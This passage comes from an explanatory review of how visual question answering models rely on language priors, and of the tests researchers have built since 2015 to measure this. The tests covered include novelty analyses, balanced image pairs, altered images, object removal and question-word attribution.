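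The answer may stay the same even if the model does get something from the image. Before it considers the image, the odds of "yes" are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The image then changes the odds:

odds of "yes" with the image = 1.5 × (how common the visual evidence is among "yes" images ÷ how common it is among "no" images)

Suppose the evidence is 1.2 times as common among the "no" images. The odds of "yes" fall to 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25 to 1, and its probability falls from 60% to about 56%. The model still answers "yes". Its answer would change only if the evidence were more than 1.5 times as common among the "no" images. Like the truncation test, the repeated-question test can't detect an effect too small to change the answer.

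On this account, repeating an answer is sensible when the visual evidence is weak, as long as new questions come from the same source as the old ones. That condition fails when blind people ask the questions, which is one of the task's intended uses. The annotators who asked "What covers the ground?" could already see the snow, so their wording hinted at the answer. A blind person who asks the same question about a photograph doesn't know the answer, so the wording no longer hints at it, and "snow" could be wrong about a wet floor.

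The researchers asked whether the field needed new kinds of models or datasets with different biases. In the 60–40 example, either could help. A model with better vision would get stronger evidence from the image, perhaps enough to overcome the odds of 1.5 to 1. If the dataset had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" images for the question, the odds would start at 1 to 1, and the weak evidence that made no difference before would be enough to change the answer.

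## Failing on unfamiliar questions and answers

Repeating a popular answer works only when new questions resemble the training data. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh also examined how models handled questions that didn't, and called the models "myopic" because they often failed on such questions.

A test example can be unfamiliar in two ways. The input is unfamiliar if the training data contains no similar combination of question and image. The answer is unfamiliar if the training data contains similar combinations, but their answers are unlike the correct one.

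### The nearest-neighbour analysis

Each model combines the question and the image into a single vector, from which its last layer predicts an answer. For each test example, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh found the k nearest neighbours, the training examples with the closest vectors. They measured how unfamiliar the test example was by its average distance to these neighbours, then calculated the correlation between this distance and accuracy. A negative correlation means that accuracy falls as distance grows.

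The researchers measured how unfamiliar the answer was by comparing the correct answer with the neighbours' correct answers. They used Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors and places words used in similar contexts close together. They also reported what share of each model's mistakes they could predict from each kind of distance.

| Model | k for input distance | Correlation with input distance | Correlation with answer distance | Mistakes predicted from input distance | Mistakes predicted from answer distance |
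|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 50 | −0.41 | −0.62 | 67.5% | 74.19% |
| ATT | 15 | −0.42 | −0.62 | 66.7% | 75.41% |
| MCB | 1 | −0.14 | −0.47 | 55.08% | 70.17% |

Based on squared correlations, a straight-line relationship with input distance accounts for 17% of the variation in CNN+LSTM's accuracy, and one with answer distance accounts for 38%. For MCB, the figures are 2% and 22%. In all three models, errors were more closely linked to unfamiliar answers than to unfamiliar inputs.

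In one example, CNN+LSTM failed on an unfamiliar input with the question "What type of reception is being attended?" The correct answer was "wedding". The input's three nearest neighbours were questions about exercise equipment and desserts, at distances of 15.05, 15.13 and 15.17. For questions the model answered correctly, the average distances to the three nearest neighbours were 8.74, 9.23 and 9.50.

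The researchers described MCB's correlation of −0.14 as not significant and suggested that MCB handles new inputs better. They probably meant that the correlation was small. Their plot for CNN+LSTM shows averages over random groups of 25 test examples, and the whole validation set would make about 4,860 such groups. With that many groups, even a correlation of −0.14 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

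### The green cone

In another example, the question was "What color are the safety cones?" and the correct answer was "green". The nearest training examples had nearly identical questions, but the cones in their photographs were all orange. CNN+LSTM got the question wrong. The training data included both cones and green things, so Agrawal, Batra and Parikh concluded that the models lacked *compositionality*, the ability to combine familiar concepts in a new way.

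That suspicion is reasonable, but a single error can't confirm it. The model may have failed to make out the cones' colour, or, as in the earlier 60–40 example, it may have detected some green but not enough to outweigh the odds it had learned in training. In either case, it might still be able to combine "green" with "cone".

The example also shows a weakness in the measure of answer distance. People use the colour words "green" and "orange" in similar contexts, so Word2Vec should place them fairly close together. A green cone would then count as only slightly unfamiliar.

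Other mistakes have different causes. For "What breed of horse is this?", the correct answer was "clydesdale" and CNN+LSTM answered "black and white". The question's five nearest neighbours also asked about breeds or kinds of horse, and annotators had answered "brown" to all of them. The model had learned from such answers to name a colour when asked for a breed.

### Why answer distance can't serve as a warning

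The researchers suggested that a model could use input distance to predict its own failures and decline to answer questions too different from its training data. This is feasible because calculating the distance requires only the question, the image and the stored training examples.

Answer distance helps to explain more mistakes, but only afterwards, because measuring it requires the correct answer. To find out that the cone question has an unfamiliar answer, someone must compare "green" with "orange", and so must already know that the cones are green, in which case they don't need the model.

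Even for input distance, the share of mistakes predicted doesn't show how reliable a warning would be, because Agrawal, Batra and Parikh did not report how many correct answers would also trigger one. Suppose CNN+LSTM answers 1,000 questions and gets 540 right and 460 wrong. A rule that catches 67.5% of the mistakes gives about 310 justified warnings. If it also flags 20% of the correct answers, it gives 108 false alarms, and 74% of its warnings are justified. But if it flags 67.5% of the correct answers, only 46% of its warnings are justified, which is no better than issuing them at random. Similarly, MCB's 55.08% would be only slightly better than chance if the rule flagged about half of all questions.

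### Other limits of the 2016 analysis

The distances come from each model's own vectors, so they depend on what the model can distinguish. If a model can't tell an alpaca from a sheep, its vector for a photograph of an alpaca will lie close to its vectors for sheep, and the photograph will count as familiar. Distances in one model's space also can't be compared directly with those in another's. The researchers used straight-line distance for CNN+LSTM but cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, for ATT and MCB. MCB's weak correlation might therefore mean that distance is a poor measure of novelty in its space, rather than that MCB handles novelty well. Measuring all three models' test examples in one independent space would have helped to show which.

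For each model, the researchers also chose the value of k that gave the strongest correlation. This makes the results look somewhat better than a value fixed in advance would, though the effect is probably small with so many test examples.

More seriously, question type may explain part of the correlation. Yes/no questions are common in the training data, so they may have closer neighbours, and models score well on them for reasons unrelated to distance. Accuracy could then fall with distance across the whole dataset even if distance made no difference among yes/no questions or among the rest. The paper's appendix breaks down the truncation and repeated-question tests by question type, but not this test.

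### New combinations of familiar words

Agrawal, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017), in *C-VQA*, tested the green-cone problem more directly by controlling which combinations of question and answer appeared in training. To do this, they rearranged the training and validation portions of the VQA dataset. They first reduced each question to its main words, so that "What color are the cones?" and "What is the color of the cones?" both became "what, color, cone". They then grouped questions with the same reduced form and the same answer, and assigned each whole group to either training or testing. They chose the training groups to cover as many of the test groups' words as possible.

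If one question about cones with the answer "green" goes into the test set, all such questions do, but the training set will usually include other questions about cones and other questions answered "green". Weighted by how often they occur, 98.8% of the concepts in the test set also appear in training. None of the question-answer pairs in C-VQA's test set occur in its training set, whereas 32.49% of the validation pairs in the original dataset also occur in training.

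The researchers trained and tested five models on each version, including two that were new to this line of work, a neural module network (NMN) and a stacked attention network (SAN). The NMN assembles a separate network for each question from small modules, such as one that finds dogs and one that counts. The SAN applies attention to the image twice.

| Model | Accuracy, original split | Accuracy, C-VQA | Loss in points |
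|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 54.23% | 46.69% | 7.5 |
| NMN | 54.83% | 49.05% | 5.8 |
| SAN | 55.86% | 45.25% | 10.6 |
| ATT | 57.09% | 50.12% | 7.0 |
| MCB | 60.97% | 54.15% | 6.8 |

All five models lost accuracy, and the NMN, whose design is meant to combine concepts, lost the least. MCB lost almost as much as ATT, so its weak correlation with input distance did not mean it could handle new combinations. This loss fits MCB's much stronger correlation with answer distance.

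But C-VQA changes which answers are common as well as the combinations. The most frequent answer to questions beginning "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing. For questions beginning "is it", such as "Is it daytime?", the correct answer is "no" in training and "yes" in testing, and MCB's accuracy on them fell by 30.77 points. To answer "yes" to "Is it daytime?", a model only has to stop relying on a pattern that held throughout its training, which hardly requires combining concepts in a new way.

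This seems to explain much of the loss. MCB's accuracy fell by 10.3 points on yes/no questions but by 4.3 on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers. If yes/no questions make up their usual 38% of the test, they account for more than half of MCB's total loss. C-VQA is therefore stronger evidence that models relied on the training frequencies than that they couldn't combine concepts. A later dataset, VQA-CP, deliberately changes those frequencies.

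### Rare answers in ordinary data

A test that reverses the usual answers is artificial, and a model could do well on it by learning to avoid answers that were common in training. In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) raised this objection and built a test called GQA-OOD ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution"). Models train on ordinary data, and the test scores them separately on common and rare answers.

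The test uses GQA, a dataset of real photographs with automatically generated questions. GQA sorts questions into narrow groups, such as questions about the colour of roses. Kervadec and colleagues kept only the groups in which some answers are much more common than others. They measured this with normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log d

Here pᵢ is the share of questions with answer i, and d is the number of different answers in the group. The value is 1 if all answers are equally common. They kept only groups with a value below 0.9. Within each group, they counted an answer as rare if it occurred no more than 1.2 times as often as the average answer.

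A group of 100 questions about roses might have 70 answers of "red", 15 of "white", 10 of "yellow" and 5 of "blue". Its normalised entropy is 0.66, so the group is kept. Each answer occurs 25 times on average, which makes the limit for a rare answer 30, so "red" is common and the other three are rare. Whether an answer is rare depends on the group, and "red" would probably be rare for violets.

The table shows some of the results. BUTD and LXMERT both start from objects that a detector found in the photograph, and LXMERT was also pretrained extensively on images and text.

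| Model | Common answers | Rare answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only LSTM | 34.8% | 24.0% | 10.8 |
| BUTD | 49.1% | 42.1% | 7.0 |
| LXMERT | 57.7% | 49.8% | 7.9 |

LXMERT was more accurate on rare answers than BUTD was on common ones, so better models improved on unfamiliar cases. But the accuracy gap between common and rare answers did not shrink. It also widened as Kervadec and colleagues tightened the definition of "rare", until the models scored about 30 points lower on rare answers than they did overall. When the correct answer was rare, LXMERT gave a common one 25% of the time, rising to 42% for the rarest answers.

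One model didn't have to interpret photographs because it received GQA's own list of the objects in each image. Its accuracy was nearly the same however rare the answer was, which suggests that the other models fell back on common answers largely because they couldn't extract enough from the image. The comparison slightly favors this model, because a list that contains "blue" makes a blue rose as easy to identify as a red one.

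The result may also explain why three training methods designed to weaken language priors didn't help. A model can become less inclined to answer "red" without getting better at recognising blue. The methods lowered BUTD's accuracy on rare answers from 42.1% to between 30.8% and 35.7%.

### Altered versions of familiar things

The 2016 method is hard to apply to current VLMs because outside researchers can't search the training data of most commercial models for nearest neighbours. They can instead alter images of something whose normal form is well known. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five VLMs this way: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On unaltered images, all five identified the subjects and counted their parts with 100% accuracy. The table gives their average accuracy on the main test images.

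| Subject | Alteration | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% |
| Logos of car and shoe brands | A changed feature, such as an extra stripe | 6.13% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| Chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions | Half changed so that the correct answer is reversed | 50.87% |
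| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% |

The overall mean score is 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers matched the familiar version. The mean falls to 11.4% when the illusions are excluded, because their questions are yes/no and guessing would score 50%. Later models did not solve the problem. GPT-5 scored 30.72% overall, with 84.72% on chess pieces but 4.76% on animals.

Poor counting can't be the whole explanation. Moondream-2B, a small model that marks the position of each item it counts, scored 74.36% on the animals, so the extra legs were visible enough to count. Vo and colleagues also removed the backgrounds or changed them until the subject was harder to recognise. The five models' mean accuracy rose to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell to 35.12%. Familiar answers fell about twice as much as accuracy rose, so many of the new answers were wrong in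 other ways.

Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open VLM. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.26% of the time, while the full VLM scored 49.71%, about the same as guessing. They concluded that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. The comparison favours the classifier, which had trained on 5,598 images made for this task. Part of the VLM's trouble was also with counting, since it scored 65.52% when telling four plain rectangles from five, where no familiar answer could mislead it.

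Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tried to separate the two problems more cleanly. They criticised the earlier test for its limited edits and for including large counts, which are hard even without a misleading expectation. Their dataset mostly uses small numbers. It has 554 pairs of images, each a kind of balanced pair, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears.

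Sixteen VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered multiple-choice questions with four options. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. The majority vote of 25 people scored 98.9% on normal images and 97.5% on altered ones, though a majority vote is usually more reliable than one person's answer.

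When the models made errors on altered images, they gave the usual count 77% of the time. They gave it more often when a part was missing (64–67% of answers) than when there were extra parts (22–36%). Vo and colleagues found that larger open models gave the familiar answer more often than smaller ones, while Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite in every model family they compared except Gemma-3.

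Unlike the language priors of 2016, these errors depend on the image. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the animal's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", the results hardly changed. The question no longer named the animal, so the models must have recognised it from the image and then given its usual count. Their answers did not depend enough on the part of the image that the question was about.

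The main results are for models answering without a reasoning step. Turning on reasoning for four open models raised their average accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points. Alzahrani and colleagues did not run that comparison on GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5, which might gain more from reasoning.

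## Asking the same question of paired images

The four-eared rabbit and its ordinary counterpart form a balanced pair, two images for which the same question has different correct answers. Researchers first made such pairs from clip art in 2015. A model that ignores the image must give the same answer for both images, so it can be right about at most one.

Suppose a test has 100 such pairs. The model that ignores the image answers correctly for at most 100 of the 200 images, an accuracy of 50%, and never for both images in a pair. Another model might answer correctly for both images in half the pairs and for neither in the rest. Its accuracy is also 50%, so average accuracy can't distinguish the two models, but its pair score is 50% instead of 0%. A pair score above zero doesn't by itself show that a model used the image, because on yes/no questions, tossing a coin for each image would average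 50% accuracy and a pair score of 25%.

### Redrawing clip-art scenes

Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, made pairs from the clip-art scenes in the VQA dataset, using only yes/no questions. The existing questions could often be answered correctly without the scene. Answering "yes" every time scored 68.67%, and giving the most common answer to questions with the same first four words scored 75.11%. A network that received the whole question but no scene scored 78.90%.

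Some of these patterns came from the question writers. They tended to ask about leaves when a tree was bare, so always answering "no" scored 98.18% on questions beginning "are there leaves on". Other patterns came from the clip-art library, which had no rain and no open doors.

To balance the data, Zhang and colleagues asked paid workers to change each scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into clear sky. The question still had to make sense, so a worker couldn't change the answer to "Is the woman sitting on a couch?" by deleting the woman.

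In the old test set, 92.65% of the examples had no partner with the opposite answer, compared with 20.48% in the new one. For most of the examples still without a partner, a worker had made a new scene, but the most common answer from ten other people wasn't the one the worker had intended. For the others, the library didn't contain what the change required.

The table shows accuracy on the balanced test and the share of pairs for which a model got both scenes right.

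| Model | Accuracy, old training data | Accuracy, balanced training data | Pairs right, old training data | Pairs right, balanced training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 65.98% | 63.33% | 0% | 0% |
| Summary of the whole scene | 65.89% | 71.03% | 3.20% | 23.13% |
| Attention to the objects in the question | 68.08% | 74.65% | 9.84% | 34.73% |

The question-only model can exceed 50% accuracy because the VQA scoring rule sometimes gives credit to both "yes" and "no". Always answering "no" scores 63.85% on this test. This makes accuracy hard to interpret, but the pair scores are much clearer. With the old training data, the attention model's accuracy was only 2 points above the question-only model's, and it got fewer than 10% of the pairs right. That is worse than random guessing, presumably because the model so often gave both scenes the same answer.

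Weak image recognition can't explain much of this, because the models received a description of the scene instead of pixels. The description listed the objects and could include their positions, poses and facial expressions. Training on balanced data, with the same kind of description and slightly fewer examples, raised the attention model's pair score from 9.84% to 34.73%. The model trained on the old data had apparently learned to ignore information it could have used. But balanced training also lowered the model's accuracy on the old test from 79.20% to 72.80%, because the habits learned from the old data still helped there.

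### Finding a second photograph

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to photographs and all types of question. Workers couldn't rearrange a photograph like clip art, so they looked for another one. For each original photograph, the researchers used VGGNet to find the 24 others with the closest image vectors. A worker saw these along with the question and its original answer, and picked a photograph for which the question made sense but the answer was different. Ten more workers then answered the question for the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million combinations of image and question, nearly twice as many as the original.

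Goyal and colleagues balanced each question separately because, even in a dataset with as many "yes" as "no" answers overall, a question-only model could still learn which answer usually follows a given opening phrase. In the original data, the answer to questions beginning "is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, and the answer to those beginning "is the man standing" was "no" 69% of the time.

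The balancing was only partly successful. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, either because the object was so small that the neighbouring images didn't include it or because the alternative was rare. "What color is the banana?" was hard to balance because few photographs show a banana that isn't yellow. The method therefore tended to miss questions with very strong language priors. In about 9% of cases, the ten new annotators' most common answer matched the original answer. Even so, the answers became more evenly spread, and their entropy rose by 56% on average across question types.

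By a rough calculation, a model that ignores the image could answer correctly for at most 60% of the photographs. Of 100 original questions, 22 have no second photograph, about 7 have a second photograph with the same answer, and the other 71 have one with a different answer. The model could be right for all 22 single photographs, all 14 photographs in the pairs with the same answer, and one photograph in each of the other 71 pairs, which makes 107 of 178. A real model would do worse because it has to guess which answers are correct.

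Goyal and colleagues trained and tested the three models from the 2016 study on both versions. They also tested a question-only model with nearly the same design as CNN+LSTM.

| Training and test data | Question only | CNN+LSTM | ATT | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old training, old test | 48.21% | 54.40% | 57.09% | 60.36% |
| Old training, new test | 41.40% | 47.56% | 50.31% | 54.22% |
| New training (same amount), new test | 41.47% | 49.23% | 51.88% | 56.08% |
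| New training (full set), new test | 43.01% | 51.62% | 54.57% | 59.14% |

All three full models scored 6 or 7 points lower on the new test than on the old one. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the models had been relying on language priors, and the question-only model's nearly equal drop supports this. But the image added as much accuracy as before, since CNN+LSTM scored 6.2 points higher than the question-only model on both tests.

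Balanced training made the image more useful to both models. With the same amount of training data, CNN+LSTM's lead over the question-only model grew from 6.2 points to 7.8, and with the full set it reached 8.6. MCB's lead grew from 12.8 points to 14.6 and then 16.1. These gains were much smaller than those in the clip-art experiment.

Yes/no questions were again the most affected. MCB's accuracy on them fell from 81.20% to 70.40% on the new test, and training on the full balanced dataset raised it to 77.37%. On questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers, its accuracy fell by only 3.3 points.

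Goyal and colleagues reported that ATT, trained on the old data, gave both photographs the same answer in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in 13.5%. A model with an accuracy of around 50% would get both right in about 25% of pairs if success on one photograph were unrelated to success on the other. ATT had seemed fairly responsive to the image in the repeated-question test, where it gave the same answer for at least half the photographs on only 42% of questions. The pairs are a harder test because the photographs are similar and nearly every repeated answer is a mistake.

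After training on balanced data, ATT gave the same answer for both images in 49.4% of pairs and answered correctly for both in 17.7%. If it was trained on the full balanced set, some of the improvement may have come from having twice as much data.

### Editing the photograph itself

*Towards Causal VQA* used software to remove an object from an image and fill in the gap, which allows a tighter comparison than two separate photographs. It tested whether the model's answer stayed the same when the object was irrelevant, meaning that neither the question nor the answer mentioned it. For objects that the model had to count, the test was whether the answer fell by one.

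The researchers used only questions on which all ten annotators agreed. They also avoided removing objects that were large or that overlapped a lot with the objects mentioned in the question. The table shows how often three models failed each check. The attention model and the module network are newer than the models tested in 2016.

| Model | Answer changed when it shouldn't have | Count didn't fall by one | Accuracy on original counting questions |
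|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 17.9% | 81.4% | 39.4% |
| Attention model | 7.9% | 78.4% | 49.9% |
| Module network | 6.5% | 78.9% | 47.9% |

Failures on the first check show that a model's answer depends on the image, but perhaps on the wrong part of it.

A few of these failures may have been reasonable. Three people checked a sample of 4,960 edited examples on which at least one model had changed its answer. All three agreed that the original answer still held in 91.3% of cases. But the removed object may still have been relevant. In one example, removing the ball from a soccer field led all three models to answer "tennis". The correct answer hadn't changed, but a ball is good evidence of which sport people are playing.

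*Towards Causal VQA* concludes from its counting results that models which could count *n* objects failed to count *n* − 1 more than 75% of the time. This isn't quite right, because the totals include cases where the first count was already wrong. CNN+LSTM went from a right count to a wrong one in 28.69% of cases. Its answers were consistent in 18.59%, which includes every case where it got both counts right. So at least 61% of its correct counts (28.69 ÷ (28.69 + 18.59)) were followed by a wrong one. The minimum for the other two models is also about 60%.

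CNN+LSTM also went from a wrong count to a right one in 20.57% of cases. The researchers took such changes as a sign that counting became easier without misleading objects in the image. But a model that always answers "2" would also go from wrong to right whenever the software removed one of three objects.

Training on edited images cut CNN+LSTM's failure rate on counting from 83.8% to 59.6% and the attention model's from 77.7% to 52.7%, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary photographs. Because the same software edited the training and test images, the models may partly have learned to lower their counts when they detected retouching. Training helped much less with irrelevant objects, where CNN+LSTM's failure rate fell from 17.2% to 16.1%.

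### Two images and two questions

Asking one question about a pair of images doesn't test whether the model uses the question. *NaturalBench* (2024) tests this by combining two images with two questions. If the answers to the first question are "yes" for image A and "no" for image B, the answers to the second are "no" for A and "yes" for B.

The benchmark reports the share of individual answers that are correct, along with three stricter scores. Question accuracy requires the right answer to one question for both images, image accuracy requires the right answers to both questions about one image, and group accuracy requires all four answers to be right. The table gives the scores of some simple strategies.

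| Strategy | Single answers | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignore the image: "yes" to one question, "no" to the other | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Ignore the question: "yes" for one image, "no" for the other | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Toss a coin each time | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |

The last figure is the probability of four correct guesses in a row, (1/2)⁴ or 1/16. A model has to use both the question and the image to score well above it. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers without the images, it still didn't beat chance on the other half.

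The researchers searched collections of captioned photographs for pairs of images that two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, matched with the wrong captions. ChatGPT used the captions to write questions with opposite answers, and the researchers kept a question only if two people agreed on the answer for each image. The English part of the benchmark has 7,600 combinations of image and question, in 1,900 groups of four. Some questions offer two options, A and B, instead of "yes" and "no".

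GPT-4o had the best group accuracy among the 2024 models, at 39.6%, compared with 92.1% for people. A revised edition added two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The last column below is each model's single-answer accuracy raised to the fourth power, which is the group accuracy it would have if its four answers were equally likely to be right and its errors were independent.

| Who or what answers | Single answers | Question accuracy | Group accuracy | Group accuracy if errors were unrelated |
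|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (3B language model) | 56.2% | 14.0% | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B language model) | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 90.4% |

BLIP-2 did better than chance on single answers but worse than chance on groups, as happens when a model keeps repeating an answer. LLaVA-1.5's group score was also well below what unrelated errors would produce. The gap is smaller for GPT-4o and absent for o3. o3 got about 14% of single answers wrong, and scattered errors at that rate are enough to spoil 45% of the groups, so its group score of 55.1% doesn't mean that it ignores the image nearly half the time. o3 could still be repeating some answers, because errors that cluster in difficult groups would raise its group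 score and hide the effect.

Related tests provide evidence on models from 2026. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (Gu, Leong and colleagues, 2026) turned the benchmark's questions into matching tasks, in which a model chooses the right statement for an image or the right image for a statement. It then measured whether these choices agreed with the model's yes/no answers, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Across 11 open VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B, consistency was well below accuracy on this and other benchmarks. All 11 are fairly small, so larger models might be more consistent.

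*CDH-Bench* (2026) compares the accuracy of larger commercial models on images that contradict common sense and on ordinary ones. On yes/no questions, GPT-5.4 scored 63.67% on the unusual images and 93.33% on the ordinary ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.33% and 87.67%, so it showed no preference for the ordinary answer in this format. It did worse on the unusual images when the questions were multiple-choice.

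If each unusual image has one ordinary partner, these figures also limit the possible pair scores. GPT-5.4 made errors on 36.33% of the unusual images and 6.67% of the ordinary ones. It got both images right in 57% of pairs if its errors never fell in the same pair, and in about 64% if they overlapped as much as possible. The range for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 78% to 88%. Averaging each model's two accuracies gives 78.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which probably understates the difference between them.

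### When the two images look the same to the model

A model may repeat an answer because it can't tell the images apart, rather than because it ignores them. The way researchers choose pairs makes this explanation more likely. Goyal and colleagues picked candidate images with similar features in VGGNet, the same network that CNN+LSTM and ATT used to process images. *NaturalBench* uses photographs that CLIP and BLIP-2 confused, and many of the VLMs it tests, including LLaVA-1.5, use a version of CLIP as their image encoder.

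An experiment in *NaturalBench* helps to separate the explanations. Normally, a model answers "yes" if it gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 90% for image A and 65% for image B, and the correct answers are "yes" and "no". It answers "yes" both times and fails the pair, even though the image affected its probabilities. The researchers adjusted the threshold for answering "yes" separately for each pair so that the model had to give different answers. In this example, any threshold between 65% and 90% would make both answers correct.

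With this change, GPT-4o's question accuracy rose from 65.0% to 94.0% and LLaVA-1.5's from 38.6% to 86.2%. Chance accuracy also rose, from 25% to 50%, because a model that must give different answers can only get both right or both wrong. GPT-4o would get about half of the pairs it couldn't distinguish right by luck, so its 6% failure rate suggests that it couldn't distinguish the images in about 12% of pairs. It had originally failed on 35%. On this estimate, most of its original failures came from a preference for certain answers, such as "yes" or "B", rather than poor vision.

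The adjusted scores don't show how well the models would do in ordinary use. The adjustment relies on knowing that the two images have different answers, and a person who asks about a single photograph can't supply that information. But the experiment does show how sensitive a model can be to the image even when it gives the same answer for both images.

Another approach is to show the model both images at once. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) asks VLMs to compare images that differ only slightly. Mistakes in such a comparison can't come from a habit of giving every image the same answer, although they could still come from a preference for one of the answer options.

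Correct answers to both images in a pair can also be misleading. If one photograph shows a man surfing and the other a man skiing, a model could answer "What is the man doing?" correctly for both by detecting water and snow, without using anything about the man. Replacing a single object in an image, as some tests from 2026 do, removes most of these extra clues.

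## Deleting, adding and rewording question words: tests since 2018

Balanced pairs change the image but keep the question. Since 2018, researchers have also tested models by deleting, replacing or adding words anywhere in the question while keeping the image the same. The truncation test of 2016 only removed words from the end.

Such tests can reveal two opposite faults. A model may keep its answer when the question's meaning changes, such as answering "4" to both "How many burners are there?" and "How many burners are turned on?" when only one is on. It may also change its answer when the meaning stays the same, such as answering "4" to "How many burners are there?" but "2" to "Tell me how many burners there are". A model that answers "4" to everything would get full marks on a test that only rewords questions without changing their meaning.

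### Scoring each word with integrated gradients

Mudrakarta and colleagues studied which words a network's answers depended on, using an attention network that Kazemi and Elqursh designed in 2017. Like the models of 2016, it encodes the question with an LSTM and chooses from a fixed list, in this case of 3,000 answers. It scored 61.1% on the validation set.

They used *integrated gradients*, a method that divides the credit for an answer among the words of the question. It compares the real question, x, with an empty one, x′, and keeps the image the same. If F is the probability that the network gives to its chosen answer, the score of word i is:

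IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ] dα

The network represents words as numbers, so it can process a blend of the empty question (α = 0) and the real one (α = 1). For each blend, the derivative measures how much the probability would change if the numbers for word i changed slightly. The integral averages these derivatives from α = 0 to α = 1, and the method multiplies the average by the total change in the word's numbers.

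The word scores add up to the difference between the two probabilities. Suppose a network gives "2" a probability of 10% with an empty question and 90% with "How many zebras?" The three scores then add up to 80 percentage points, perhaps 10 for "how", 50 for "many" and 20 for "zebras". The method averages the derivative over the path because the probability might reach 90% halfway along and then stay flat. The derivative at the real question would then be zero, and using it alone would make it look as if no word had any effect.

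In one example, the network correctly answered "very" to "How symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores. The researchers then changed low-scoring words, asking how spherical the bricks were and "how fast are the bricks speaking", and the network still answered "very" to both. Across many questions, the highest scores mostly went to words such as "there", "what", "how" and "doing", while nouns often scored very low.

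Mudrakarta and colleagues left out questions for which the network gave the same answer to an empty question, because the scores aren't informative in those cases. But the words in those questions had the least effect on the answer, so the scores don't cover the most extreme failures to use the question.

### Keeping, replacing and adding words

The researchers next tested how few words the network needed. They ranked words by how often each had the highest score in a question, then deleted all but the top words from every question. When "color" was the only word they kept, the network retained more than half of its original accuracy.

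With empty questions, the network kept 44.3% of its original accuracy, or about 27% in absolute terms. Keeping the word "color" raised this to only a little over 30.5%, and most questions were still empty because they don't contain that word. The next five words on the list were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how", which mostly indicate what type of answer to give.

Answering "yes" to every question scores almost 30% on the test questions without using the image. The result for empty questions therefore doesn't show that the network relied largely on the image, although Mudrakarta and colleagues took it as evidence of that.

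In another test, they replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated word that usually had a low score, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". The network gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so it evidently didn't need the subject to produce those answers. It's less clear that the answers should have changed. "What color is the childhood?" has no correct answer, but the network must always output an answer, and "red" is still a reasonable guess if the photograph shows one large red bus.

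The researchers also looked for the opposite fault by adding phrases that shouldn't affect the answer. They built some of these phrases from words that strongly influenced the network's answers and others from words that had little influence.

| Phrase added before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
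| All three of the above combined | 19% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| All three of these milder phrases combined | 46.9% |

The combined figures are for a worst case, in which an attacker can use whichever of the three phrases makes the network fail. But each phrase built from important words roughly halved the accuracy on its own. The word "many" normally indicates that the answer is a number, so "in not many words, what color is the bus?" could mislead the network. Unfamiliarity probably contributed too, since people rarely begin a question about a photograph this way, but it can't explain why "answer this" lowered accuracy so much less.

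The same network therefore often kept its answer when the subject of the question became nonsense, and often changed a correct answer to a wrong one when the meaning hadn't changed. Both faults are likely if an answer depends too much on a few common words. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) also used integrated gradients to write simple questions that a VQA model got wrong even though they kept their original meaning. The work was motivated by concern for blind people who might depend on such a model.

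### Cutting a question until the answer changes

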